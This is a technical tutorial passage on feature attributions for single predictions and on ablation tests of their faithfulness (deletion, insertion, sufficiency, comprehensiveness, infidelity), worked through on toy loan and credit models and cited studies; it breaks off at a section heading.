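# Local and global ablation tests for explanations of single predictions

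## Explicands, attributions and ablation

A feature attribution explains one prediction of a machine learning model by scoring how far each input feature raised or lowered the output. An ablation test checks those scores by replacing the features with other values, starting with the highest-scoring feature, and recording the model's output after each step. Researchers run this test on single inputs, but they usually compare explanation methods by averaging the results over thousands of inputs.

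Attributions are popular because most models now in use are hard to understand by inspection. A neural network or a large ensemble of decision trees performs so many operations that its parameters do not reveal what role a feature plays. Regulators still want reasons for decisions. *Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Value Feature Attributions* (Chen, 2022) mentions the adverse action notices that lenders send to rejected applicants under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

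Explaining one prediction differs from describing what a model relies on in general. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with bicycles. Wheels and a handlebar may distinguish bicycles from other objects on average, but if they are hidden in a photograph, they cannot be the reason the classifier recognised a bicycle there. The reason might instead be the person riding it.

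### A loan applicant and her scores

Suppose a lender has a model *f* that takes three facts about an applicant and returns a risk score, higher meaning riskier. The facts are the amount she requests in thousands of dollars, the number of bank accounts she has open, and her age. With invented numbers, let the model be

$$f = 0.1 \times \text{amount} + 0.2 \times \text{accounts} - 0.03 \times \text{age}.$$

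Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, use the term "explicand" for the single input whose prediction needs explaining. For example, if a model returns 1.7 for a 50-year-old applicant who has six accounts and asks for 20 thousand dollars, she is the explicand.

An attribution method compares the explicand with a baseline, which is an input or a set of inputs. Suppose the baseline is the lender's average applicant, who is 40, has four accounts, asks for 12 thousand dollars and scores 0.8. The explicand scores 1.7, so the method has a difference of 0.9 to divide among the three features. For a linear model with the average as baseline, *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) calculates each feature's attribution by multiplying its coefficient by the difference between the explicand's value and the mean.

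| Feature | Explicand | Baseline | Coefficient | Attribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amount (thousands) | 20 | 12 | 0.1 | +0.8 |
| Open accounts | 6 | 4 | 0.2 | +0.4 |
| Age | 50 | 40 | −0.03 | −0.3 |

A positive attribution means that the feature raised the output compared with the baseline. Here the large loan raised the applicant's risk score the most, and her age lowered it.

A different baseline would have produced different scores, and some popular baselines have problems. A common choice is to set every input to zero, but the attributions then depend on how the variables are coded. Chen shows this in a linear model of height, weight and gender. If the programmer codes male as 0, a man's gender gets an attribution of zero. If the programmer codes male as 1 and adjusts the model so that every prediction stays the same, his gender gets −10. The mean baseline avoids this problem,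 but the mean of a gender variable falls between male and female, a value that no one in the dataset has.

Many methods therefore compare the explicand with a set of baselines, one at a time, and average the attributions. For Shapley values, described next, *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that this gives the same result as averaging the model's outputs over those baselines and then computing the attributions.

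### The Shapley value

The table was easy to fill in because each feature of the toy model acts alone. Suppose the model also adds 1.0 whenever an applicant both requests more than 15 thousand dollars and has more than five accounts open. The explicand meets both conditions, so her score rises to 2.7 and the difference from the baseline grows to 1.9. Neither feature produces the extra 1.0 without the other, so it is unclear which should get the credit.

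We can find out by starting from the baseline and switching the features to the applicant's values one by one. If the amount goes first, it adds 0.8, and the accounts then add 1.4 because they complete the pair. If the accounts go first, they add 0.4, and the amount then adds 1.8. The Shapley value of a feature is the average of what it adds over all possible orders. This is 1.3 for the amount, 0.9 for the accounts and −0.3 for age, which contributes the same in every order.

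The idea comes from game theory, where Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way to divide what a group earns among its members. Chen describes it with a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up for work: each employee's share is a weighted average of how much more the company makes with her than without her, taken over every group of colleagues she could join. For a model with a set *N* of *n* features, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

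$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

Here *v*(*S*) is the model's output on an input where the features in *S* have the explicand's values and all others have the baseline's. The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

Shapley values have a property that the literature calls efficiency:

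$$\sum_{i} \phi_i = f(\text{explicand}) - f(\text{baseline}).$$

Efficiency holds because the steps in any single order lead from the baseline's output to the explicand's, so they add up to the difference between the two, and averaging over orders doesn't change that sum. In the example, 1.3 + 0.9 − 0.3 = 1.9. With a set of baselines, the average output over the set replaces *f*(baseline). Sundararajan and Najmi regard efficiency as part of what the attribution problem means, since the aim is to divide up the whole difference.

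Efficiency only fixes the total, so the sum is a weak check on any individual score. If someone moved 0.5 from the amount to age, the scores would still sum to 1.9 but would describe the model wrongly. Errors are also likely in practice, because the number of subsets in the formula doubles with each added feature, and software for larger models has to estimate the Shapley values or rely on assumptions about the model. Chen counts 24 distinct algorithms for doing so. Many attribution methods do not try to compute Shapley values.

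### Faithful or merely plausible

Faithfulness is how well an explanation describes what the model computes, and plausibility is how convincing it looks to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complain that researchers often confuse the two, which they consider dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation of it. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will be misled about how the model reached its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest this may be the worst case of all.

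Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people should not be asked to judge which explanations are right, because anyone who could tell would already understand the model and not need an explanation. Comparing an explanation with features that people marked as important in advance does not work either. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, give the example of a photograph of a car on a road. If the classifier recognises cars partly by the road beneath them, a faithful explanation highlights the road and therefore scores worse against a box drawn around the car. They also show a photograph of sheep in which a standard image classifier detects a cow. Their method attributes this detection to a black sheep. Annotators could not have marked the right pixels in advance, because there is no cow in the picture.

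In their lecture slides *Evaluating XAI*, Covert and Lee (2022) note more generally that comparing an explanation with human knowledge tests the model and the explanation together. A poor result may mean that the explanation is wrong, or that it correctly describes a model that uses the wrong signals.

Once the baseline is fixed, the correct scores for the linear loan model can be calculated from its coefficients. Most models have no such coefficients, and even the definition of "correct" is open to argument. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, then computed Shapley values in two ways. When they filled in missing features without regard to the known ones, body mass index got a score of zero, because the model never receives it. When they filled in missing features with values that fit the known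 ones, body mass index got credit because it is correlated with features the model does use. They call the first approach true to the model and the second true to the data, and argue that the choice should depend on the application. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the correct way to turn a model into a Shapley game as a source of controversy. By the definition of faithfulness above, though, zero is the better score, since changing a person's body mass index cannot change this model's output.

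That last remark appeals to an intervention, which is to change the input and see what the model does. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) links the removal of features to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which looks for a cause by comparing two cases that are alike except in one circumstance. The same logic can test an explanation. If the amount requested raised the applicant's risk score the most, replacing it with the average amount should lower the score more than replacing her age with the average age would. The test doesn't require anyone to say in advance which features ought to matter, and it works as well on a mistaken prediction as on a good one.

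Ablation is still an indirect test. In the loan example, setting the amount back to 12 thousand dollars lowers the score by 1.8, although the amount's Shapley value is 1.3, because the change also removes the extra 1.0. Jacovi and Goldberg note that such tests assume that different parts of the input contribute independently, but they do not endorse this assumption. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) argues more broadly that every measure of faithfulness is a proxy with its own assumptions, that results can differ between tasks and models, and that validating these measures remains an open problem.

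### Pixel flipping, deletion and insertion

Ablation tests of attributions developed in image recognition. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach and colleagues (2015) introduced a method that passes a neural network's output back through its layers until every pixel has a score, which is its share of the output. They tested the scores on images of handwritten digits, where nearly every pixel is black or white and can be flipped to the other. When they flipped the pixels of 1,011 threes and 983 fours, highest scores first, the average prediction for the correct digit fell sharply. It fell very slowly when they instead flipped the pixels with scores closest to zero.

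Some of the highest scores belonged to blank pixels. Flipping those pixels turned a three into an eight, since the gaps on the left of a three distinguish it from an eight. Bach and colleagues took this as a reason not to grade explanations by whether they highlight the digit itself.

Photographs aren't made up of only black and white pixels that can be swapped, so Samek and colleagues overwrote nine-by-nine-pixel squares with random values. They started with the most relevant square and stopped after 100, about 16 percent of the image. They did this for 5,040 images from each of three collections, averaged the fall in the classifier's score, and compared each method with a random order of squares. The method from Bach's group performed best on all three collections. Scores based on the network's gradients did worse than random order on one of them, which might not have been apparent from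 looking at a few heatmaps.

Petsiuk and colleagues gave the test the form that many later papers use. Their deletion test removes pixels from the image in order of importance. A good explanation makes the probability of the predicted class drop early, leaving a small area under the curve. Their insertion test starts from a heavily blurred image and restores the most important pixels first, so a good explanation makes the probability rise early and leaves a large area. Both tests summarize the curve with a single area score. By 2020, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, a review of the field, was presenting pixel flipping as a practical test of faithfulness. In one of its examples, a photograph of a Swiss mountain dog lost most of its prediction score after 10 percent of the flipping, although it still looked almost intact.

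Chen and colleagues applied the procedure, with little change, to a model of loan default trained on records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value, replaced up to ten of them in that order with their average values, and tracked the predicted risk. On average, the risk fell much further with the scores that were true to the model than with those that were true to the data. But the results varied widely among applicants. Those who were already close to average, or whose risk was already low, had little to gain from the changes.

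An applicant who is refused a loan and given a list of scores wants to know whether this explanation of this prediction is right. The evidence closest to her case is a local ablation test, run on her input alone. The lender has to choose one method for all applicants, so it needs to know whether the method is good on average. The usual evidence for that is a global curve, which is the average of many local tests. The applicant cannot tell from that average whether her own explanation is right.

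## Testing one explanation by ablating its features in order

To run the local ablation test on one explanation, the lender needs the model, the applicant's data, her attributions and a replacement value for each feature.

1. Compute the attributions for the explicand.
2. Sort the features with positive attributions from highest to lowest.
3. Record the model's output on the unchanged explicand.
4. Write the replacement value over the first feature on the list and record the output again.
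5. Do the same with the next feature, leaving the earlier ones replaced, until the list runs out.
6. Return to the unchanged explicand and repeat steps 3 to 5 with the negative features, starting with the most negative.

If *x* is the explicand and *r* holds the replacement values, the input after *k* steps is

$$x^{(k)}_i = \begin{cases} r_i & \text{if feature } i \text{ is among the first } k \text{ on the list,} \\ x_i & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

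The local curve plots *f*(*x*⁽ᵏ⁾) against *k*. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* describes the same procedure in its text, but its printed formula keeps the top *k* features and replaces the rest. Anyone programming the test should follow the text.

For a classifier, *f* is the score of the class the model predicted for the explicand. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, hold that class fixed, so if the model predicted "dog" for the original picture, the curve follows the score for "dog" even after the alterations change the predicted class. The score can be a probability or its log-odds, and Covert and Lee expect that choice to make little difference.

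### A worked example

Take a model with four features and one interaction:

$$f = 2a + b - 1.5c + 3ad.$$

Every feature of the explicand is 1, and the baseline and replacement values are all 0. The model returns 4.5 for the explicand and 0 for the baseline. The term 3*ad* adds 3 when *a* and *d* are both present and nothing otherwise, so the Shapley value splits this 3 equally between them. The attributions are 3.5 for *a*, 1.5 for *d*, 1 for *b* and −1.5 for *c*, which sum to 4.5.

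The positive run replaces *a*, then *d*, then *b*.

| Replaced so far | What remains of *f* | Output | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nothing | 2 + 1 − 1.5 + 3 | 4.5 | |
| *a* | 1 − 1.5 | −0.5 | −5.0 |
| *a*, *d* | 1 − 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| *a*, *d*, *b* | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.0 |

Replacing *a* lowers the output by 5.0 because it removes 2*a* and all of 3*ad*. Replacing *d* then changes nothing, since *d* affects the output only through 3*ad* and that term is already zero. Replacing *b* lowers the output by 1.0, which equals its attribution because *b* acts alone. In the negative run, replacing *c* raises the output from 4.5 to 6.0, which also matches its attribution.

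The score of 1.5 for *d* can be right even though the step is flat. Going from the baseline to the explicand, *d* adds 3 if *a* is already present and 0 if it is not. Each case occurs in half of the possible orders, so its average contribution is 1.5. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022) point out in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* that a curve includes a feature's effect alongside only one subset of the other features, whereas the feature's Shapley value uses every such subset, and there are eight in this example.

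### Signs, ties and recalculated scores

Using separate runs for positive and negative features makes the expected direction of change clear. Replacing positive features should lower the output, so a better explanation gives a lower curve, while replacing negative features should raise it, so a better explanation gives a higher one. If the example's features were ranked by the absolute size of their scores instead, *c* would tie with *d* for second place. Replacing *c* right after *a* would raise the output from −0.5 to 1.0, making the curve look worse even though the score for *c* is correct.

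Some tests still rank features with positive and negative attributions together. Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*, use one test that ranks time points by absolute attribution and another that discards every point with a zero or negative score. They warn that replacing only the positive points, as in the second test, may not change the prediction much. Hama and colleagues rank all features by signed attribution and replace them in that order until none are left. In the example, this means replacing *c* after the positive features, which brings the output to 0.

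Ties also need a rule, because equal scores do not determine an order. Suppose the coefficient of *b* were 1.5, so that *b* and *d* both had an attribution of 1.5. Replacing features in the order *a*, *d*, *b* would give 5.0, 0, 0, −1.5, while the order *a*, *b*, *d* would give 5.0, 0, −1.5, −1.5. The second curve is lower although the explanation is the same. Sorting software usually keeps tied features in the order of the data columns, which is repeatable but arbitrary. A tester can avoid this by replacing tied features together, or by averaging the curves from several random orders of the tied features.

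Features often tie when a method scores them in groups. Papadeas and colleagues compute one Shapley value for a whole segment of a time series, so all the points in that segment tie. They tried both giving each point the segment's full score and dividing that score by the segment's length. The choice can reverse the order of two segments. For example, a 30-point segment with a score of 6 ranks above a 5-point segment with a score of 2 if each point gets the full score. After division, the longer segment ranks lower, because its points get 0.2 each and the shorter segment's points get 0.4. Division improved the test results in the vast majority of their experiments.

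The procedure above fixes the ranking at the start. Some researchers recompute the attributions after each replacement, which would change the example. Once *a* is 0, the model reduces to *b* − 1.5*c* and *d* has an attribution of 0, so *b* is replaced next and the curve reaches −1.5 after two steps instead of three. Recomputing handles interactions better, but it requires a new explanation at every step and no longer tests only the scores that the applicant received.

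### Restoring features instead of removing them

The runs so far are deletion tests. The results below are for both deletion and insertion on the example, with all four features in the order *a*, *d*, *b*, *c*. Insertion starts here from all zeros instead of a blurred image.

| Features changed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deletion | 4.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
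| Insertion | 0 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 4.5 |

In the insertion test, restoring *d* adds 3 because *a* is already present. If the model had no interactions, the insertion curve would be the deletion curve turned upside down, and the second test would add no information.

When features interact, each test can miss what the other detects. In *Interpreting Interpretations*, Wang, Mardziel and colleagues (2020) consider a model that returns the larger of *x*₁ and *x*₂ and ignores *x*₃. All three features are 1 in the explicand, and ablating a feature sets it to 0. Either *x*₁ or *x*₂ is sufficient for the output of 1, so neither is necessary. Three explanations might rank the features as follows.

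| Ranking | Deletion | Insertion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *x*₃, *x*₂, *x*₁ | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| *x*₁, *x*₃, *x*₂ | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃ | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |

The first ranking puts the irrelevant feature on top, but its deletion curve is identical to the second ranking's. Insertion distinguishes the first ranking from the second, but not the second from the third. Wang and colleagues therefore treat deletion as a test of whether the top features are necessary and insertion as a test of whether they are sufficient.

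*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) favours deletion for images. The early steps of a deletion test stay close to the original image, whereas insertion starts from something like a black square. The paper also finds that attributions concentrated in a small area tend to score better on deletion, while spread-out ones tend to score better on insertion. Some of this difference may come from the replacement values, since Petsiuk and colleagues use a constant colour for deletion and a blurred image for insertion.

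Another variant removes the least relevant features first. Samek and colleagues expect the output to stay stable for a while and then drop sharply, and they measure the gap between the resulting curve and the ordinary deletion curve. If this variant uses the same replacement values as insertion, removing every feature produces the same altered inputs as insertion does, in reverse order.

### Testing only the top features

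An explanation that people read often consists of a few features, such as the main reasons for refusing a loan or the words that decided how a model classified a review. For such cases there are two measures that need only one altered input each. They come from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets by DeYoung and colleagues. If *T* is the set of the *k* highest-scoring features,

$$\text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(\text{only } T \text{ kept}),$$

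$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(\text{only } T \text{ removed}).$$

Despite the name, low sufficiency is good, because it means the top features alone produce almost the original output. Comprehensiveness should be high, since the output should fall a lot when those features are removed. In the example with *k* = 1, keeping only *a* gives an output of 2 and a sufficiency of 2.5, while removing only *a* gives a comprehensiveness of 5.0. With *k* = 2, keeping *a* and *d* gives an output of 5 and a sufficiency of −0.5. The output is higher than the full explicand's 4.5 because *c* is no longer there to lower it.

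Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two measures can rank two explanations in opposite orders. In the example, suppose one explanation ranks *b* first and another ranks *d* first. Keeping only *b* gives an output of 1 and keeping only *d* gives 0, so *b* has the better sufficiency. But removing *b* lowers the output by 1 and removing *d* lowers it by 3, so *d* has the better comprehensiveness. Both results are correct. *d* has no effect alone, but the model's output on this explicand depends heavily on it.

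A tester can also fix the change in output and count how many features must be replaced to reach it. Ozyegen, Ilic and Cevik (2020), in *Evaluation of Local Explanation Methods for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting*, define the Ablation Percentage Threshold as the smallest share of features that moves the output past a set threshold. They designed it for forecasts, which have no predicted class to overturn. In one of their datasets, each input covers ten features of a drugstore over 30 days, or 300 values to rank, so a result of 10 percent would mean replacing 30 values. In the four-feature example, a fall of one point requires replacing only *a*, or 25 percent of the features, and a fall of 5.5 points requires replacing 75 percent.

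For a classifier, the natural threshold is the point at which the predicted class changes. Petsiuk and colleagues show a photograph that their classifier labels "goldfish". Hama and colleagues report that covering about 4 percent of the photograph's pixels, in the order given by Petsiuk's method, changes the label.

### From a curve to an area score

The simplest area score, which Hama and colleagues use in their theory, adds up the recorded outputs:

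$$A = \sum_{k=0}^{n} f(x^{(k)}).$$

For the positive run, with three features to replace, the outputs sum to 4.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 1.5 = 2.0. The area under straight lines joining the points is this sum minus half of the first and last outputs, which leaves 0.5, counting area below zero as negative. The amount subtracted is the same for any order of the same features, so the sum and the area always agree on which order is better.

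Samek's group instead averages the fall from the original output over all the points, including the starting point. Here the falls are 0, 5, 5 and 6, so the average is 4.0. A higher average is better.

The area depends on when each change takes effect. Removing *a* from the explicand lowers the output by 5, and this counts at three points on the curve. Removing *d* by itself would lower the output by 3, and this counts at two points. Removing *b* lowers it by 1 at the last point. But *a* and *d* cannot both take away the same 3, so we have to add 3 back at the two points where both are gone. The sum is

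$$4 \times 4.5 - 3 \times 5 - 2 \times 3 - 1 \times 1 + 2 \times 3 = 2.0.$$

Hama and colleagues prove the general rule that an interaction contributes to the area only once the last of its features has changed, and then counts at every remaining point.

The area scores above are hard to compare between models because they are in units of *f* and grow with the number of features. Petsiuk and colleagues plot a probability against the share of pixels removed, so their areas lie between 0 and 1. Hama and colleagues prefer to measure the area between the curve and the straight line joining its endpoints, because a regression model's output may not be near zero at either end. In the example, the line's four points sum to 6.0 and the curve's to 2.0, so this area is 4.0.

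They also give a score for a single photograph, which a classifier confidently and correctly labels "albatross". They ranked its pixels with integrated gradients, which adds up the model's gradient along a straight path from the baseline to the explicand. The bird's eye and beak ranked highest. Turning pixels black in that order gave a deletion area of 0.27. Hama and colleagues take this to mean that about 27 percent of the pixels must be removed before the classifier stops recognizing the albatross entirely. That is right if the probability stays near 1 and then drops suddenly. But a steady decline that reached zero at 54 percent would have the same area, so it helps to look at the curve as well.

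### Deleting letters from a string

Nobody knows exactly how the albatross classifier works, so there is no independent way to check the ranking of its pixels. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, avoided this problem by building LSTMs by hand. An LSTM is a neural network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries forward information from earlier symbols. Hao set the parameters so that the network decides whether a string contains *ab*, *bc*, *cd* or *dc*, with other letters allowed in between.

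He built two versions, both of which classify every string correctly. The first keeps counts of each letter and of the letters that complete a pair with an earlier one. The second simulates a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads.

The correct answer for the string *aacb* is "true" because an *a* comes before the *b*, and the *c* is irrelevant. Deleting the *b* leaves *aac*, which contains none of the four pairs, so the best possible order ends the test after one letter, or 25 percent of the string. Deleting the two *a*s first would end it after 50 percent.

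Occlusion, which scores a letter by blanking it out and measuring the change in output, gives both *a*s a score of zero on the counting network. Either *a* can complete the pair without the other, so blanking out one has no effect. Hao counts this as an error, since the answer also depends on the *a*s. Yet occlusion does as well as possible on this string, because it ranks the *b* first.

Hao ran the test on 100 random strings, recomputing the scores after each deletion and stopping when no pair remained. Deleting a letter leaves a valid string, so he did not need replacement values. The table gives the average percentage of letters he had to delete from a string, where lower is better.

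| Method | Counting network | Automaton network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated gradients | 47.5 | 94.9 |
| Occlusion | 61.8 | 52.6 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 64.3 | 96.0 |
| Gradient × input | 65.7 | 96.0 |
| Saliency (gradient alone) | 97.8 | 96.0 |
| Random order | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| Best possible order | 42.7 | 42.7 |

Integrated gradients came close to the best possible result on the counting network but did barely better than random on the automaton, even though the two networks give the same answer to every string. How well a method explains a prediction can therefore depend on how the model computes it.

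On the automaton network, three of the methods gave a nonzero score only to the last letter. For *aacb* that letter is the *b*, so they pass the test perfectly. They fail on most strings because deleting letters in their order starts from the back, while a pair near the front keeps the answer "true".

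## What one ablation curve can and cannot confirm

On Hao's string *aacb*, methods that scored only the last letter passed the deletion test perfectly, although the answer also depends on an *a*. A good curve can therefore accompany a poor explanation. Anyone who goes from "the output fell as expected" to "this explanation is correct" relies on four premises:

1. Writing the replacement value over a feature amounts to removing it.
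2. The order of the features can stand for their scores.
3. The sets of features that the test replaces can stand for all the sets that matter.
4. A wrong explanation would have produced a worse curve.

The replacement values determine whether overwriting a feature amounts to removing it, while how badly a wrong explanation would do depends on how other orderings perform. The premises about order and about sets can fail even when everyone accepts the replacement values. Toy models are useful for showing how they fail because their Shapley values are easy to calculate.

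### Same order, same curve

In the model *f* = 2*a* + *b* − 1.5*c* + 3*ad*, the positive Shapley values are 3.5 for *a*, 1.5 for *d* and 1 for *b*. Suppose a faulty program returned 100, 0.2 and 0.1 instead. The ranking is the same, so the tester replaces the features in the same order and gets the same curve. But the faulty scores give *a* nearly all of the positive total, when its correct share is a little over half.

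An efficiency check catches this error, because the faulty scores, including −1.5 for *c*, sum to 98.8 instead of 4.5. But scores of 5.8, 0.15 and 0.05, again with −1.5 for *c*, are still wrong even though their order and total are right.

Walker, Simon and colleagues (2024) prove in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment* that adding a constant to every attribution leaves the usual insertion and deletion scores for images unchanged. When they raised every pixel's score in an attribution map for a photograph of an oystercatcher by 5 or 10 percent of the highest score, the insertion test they used gave the same result for all the maps. Testing positive and negative features separately is a little stricter, but it can detect the added constant only if a score changes sign. Adding 2 to every score in the four-feature example would move *c* from −1.5 to 0.5, so *c* would join the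 positive run and the output would rise when the tester replaced it.

One remedy compares the curve with the running share of the total attribution and subtracts a penalty where the two diverge. For a photograph of a warplane, a noisy map had a slightly better insertion score than a clean one, 0.992 against 0.975. After the penalty, the noisy map's score was 0.809 and the clean map's was 0.908.

This does test size, but it assumes that each feature's score should match its own step on the curve. In the four-feature example, *a*, *d* and *b* have 58, 25 and 17 percent of the positive attribution, while their steps make up 83, 0 and 17 percent of the fall. This comparison would penalize correct Shapley values here because *a* and *d* interact.

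### 23 sets out of four million

A model with 22 features has 2²², or 4,194,304, possible sets of features to replace. A full deletion curve covers 23 of them, including the empty set. Adding the insertion test, with the same replacement values, brings the total to 44.

For any one feature, the curve covers only one of the 2,097,152 sets of other features used to compute its Shapley value. When the first feature is removed, all 21 others are still in place, and the Shapley formula gives that set a weight of 1/22. For the eleventh feature removed, the weight is about one in 7.8 million.

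Such limited coverage would not matter if the features acted independently. Each step would then equal the feature's attribution, as it does for *b* and *c* in the example, and a tester could check the sizes of the scores too by comparing them with the steps. But one curve cannot establish that the features act independently, because a step may match its score only as a result of which features the tester had already removed.

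### When either feature is enough

Redundant features are the hardest case. Shanklin and colleagues mention a credit model that applies a penalty if either of two factors is adverse. With a penalty of 3 points, we can write this as

$$f = 3\max(a, b),$$

where both features are 1 in the explicand and 0 in the baseline. Whichever feature is switched on first adds 3 and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 1.5.

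The deletion test gives outputs of 3, 3 and 0. Replacing the top feature does not change the output, so a tester might wrongly conclude that its score of 1.5 is a mistake.

Suppose a second explanation gives *a* a score of 3 and *b* a score of 0. If the tester replaces zero-scored features last, the deletion curve is again 3, 3, 0. The insertion curve is 0, 3, 3 for both explanations, and both sets of scores sum to 3. The second explanation passes every check even though it scores *b* as irrelevant and *b* plays exactly the same role as *a*.

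A wrong explanation can even get a better result than a correct one. This can happen if we add a third feature that acts alone, so that *f* = 3 max(*a*, *b*) + *c*.

| Scores for *a*, *b*, *c* | Order | Deletion | Insertion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5, 1.5, 1 (correct) | *a*, *b*, *c* | 4, 4, 1, 0 | 0, 3, 3, 4 |
| 3, 0, 1 (wrong) | *a*, *c*, *b* | 4, 4, 3, 0 | 0, 3, 4, 4 |

The correct scores do better on deletion, but the wrong ones do better on insertion, because *b* adds nothing once *a* is back.

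Deletion has the opposite weakness when features work only in combination. In another example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high use of available credit together raise an applicant's log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley values are 2 each for credit history and credit use, 3 for delinquency and 2.5 for inquiries. The correct order therefore starts with delinquency and inquiries, and deleting features in that order gives outputs, measured from the baseline, of 9.5, 6.5, 4, 0 and 0. An explanation that gave all 4 points to credit use would put it first and produce 9.5, 5.5, 2.5, 0 and 0. This curve is lower, so the wrong explanation gets the better deletion score.

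Redundancy may also explain a result from a real network. Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, used integrated gradients and occlusion to explain the classification of a handwritten zero. Only integrated gradients gave high scores to the blank space in the middle of the digit. They then removed pixels one at a time, starting with the highest ranked. Following the occlusion ranking changed the output more at first, but after about 20 pixels the integrated gradients ranking had the larger effect. They suggest that no single pixel in the middle matters much, but that removing several together lowers the classification score. If so, the integrated gradients ranking contained information that the early part of the curve did not show.

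### Testing the size of the scores

The tests so far use scores only to sort the features. A stricter test removes a set of features, adds up their scores and compares the sum with the fall in output. Ancona and colleagues call the property behind it sensitivity-*n*. An attribution method satisfies it if, for every set *S* of *n* features,

$$\sum_{i \in S} \phi_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with } S \text{ removed}).$$

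When *n* is the total number of features, this condition is efficiency. When *n* is 1, it requires each score to equal the effect of removing that feature alone, as occlusion scores do by definition.

For the four-feature model, single removals give the following.

| Feature removed | Fall in output | Shapley value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *a* | 5 | 3.5 |
| *d* | 3 | 1.5 |
| *b* | 1 | 1 |
| *c* | −1.5 | −1.5 |

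The Shapley values for *a* and *d* each fall short by 1.5, because removing either one destroys the whole joint effect of 3. The same gap appears whenever the tester removes exactly one of the two, which happens in 8 of the 16 possible sets. In the other 8, the scores add up exactly.

No other scores would match every set either, because one number per feature isn't enough to describe interactions. To match the single removals, the scores would have to be 5, 3, 1 and −1.5, which sum to 7.5, but removing all four features lowers the output by only 4.5. Ancona and colleagues prove that the methods they study, occlusion and four methods related to gradients, satisfy sensitivity-*n* for every *n* only if the model behaves linearly.

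They therefore draw 100 random sets of a given size for each input and measure how closely the sums and the falls correlate. On a shallow network that classified film reviews, the correlation was almost perfect for all the methods at nearly every set size, which suggests that this network treated each word almost independently. In all their experiments, the correlation for occlusion fell as the sets grew.

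*Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (Bhatt, Weller and Moura, 2020) defines essentially the same measure, now called faithfulness correlation, for one input, one set size and any baseline. In the table above, the correlation is 0.98, or 0.95 if the tester removes features in pairs. The faulty scores of 100, 0.2, 0.1 and −1.5 give 0.76 with single removals, so the measure distinguishes two explanations with identical ablation curves.

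The correlation can't detect whether every score has been multiplied by ten or had the same constant added to it. Adding a constant has no effect because all the sets have the same size, so their sums shift equally. Bhatt and colleagues also warn that a random sample of sets may give an inaccurate estimate. A sample of 100 covers few of the 705,432 possible sets of eleven among 22 features, although it is much more varied than the sets in a single curve.

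Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, replace the correlation with a squared error, which does depend on the scale of the scores. If *I* is a random change that the tester subtracts from the input, the infidelity of an explanation is

$$\mathbb{E}_{I}\Bigl[\bigl(I^{\top}\phi - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

Lower infidelity is better. When every feature is 1 and its replacement is 0, the product *I*ᵀφ is the sum of the removed features' scores. For single removals in the four-feature example, infidelity is 1.125 for the Shapley values and about 2,258 for the faulty scores.

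The redundancy example shows how much infidelity depends on which features the tester removes. The table gives the infidelity of four explanations of *f* = 3 max(*a*, *b*), first when the tester removes only single features, then when the tester is equally likely to remove *a*, *b* or both.

| Scores for *a* and *b* | Single removals | All three removals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5, 1.5 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
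| 3, 0 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the test only removes features one at a time, an explanation that scores both features as irrelevant gets a perfect result. Including the joint removal corrects this, and the Shapley values then do better than the lopsided scores that the ablation curve could not rule out. But scores of 1 and 1 do better still, even though they add up to 2 and the output falls by 3 when both features are removed.

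Yeh and colleagues prove that this dependence is general. Occlusion is optimal if the tester removes one feature at a time, the gradient is optimal for very small changes to single features, and the Shapley value is optimal under one particular weighting of feature sets. The choice of changes therefore partly decides which method scores best. Low infidelity shows that the scores predict the model's response to those changes, which is useful if the user cares about those changes. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (2023) also cautions that tests based on feature removal and correlation do not guarantee that an explanation is faithful to the model's exact behaviour.

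### Completeness in parts of the input

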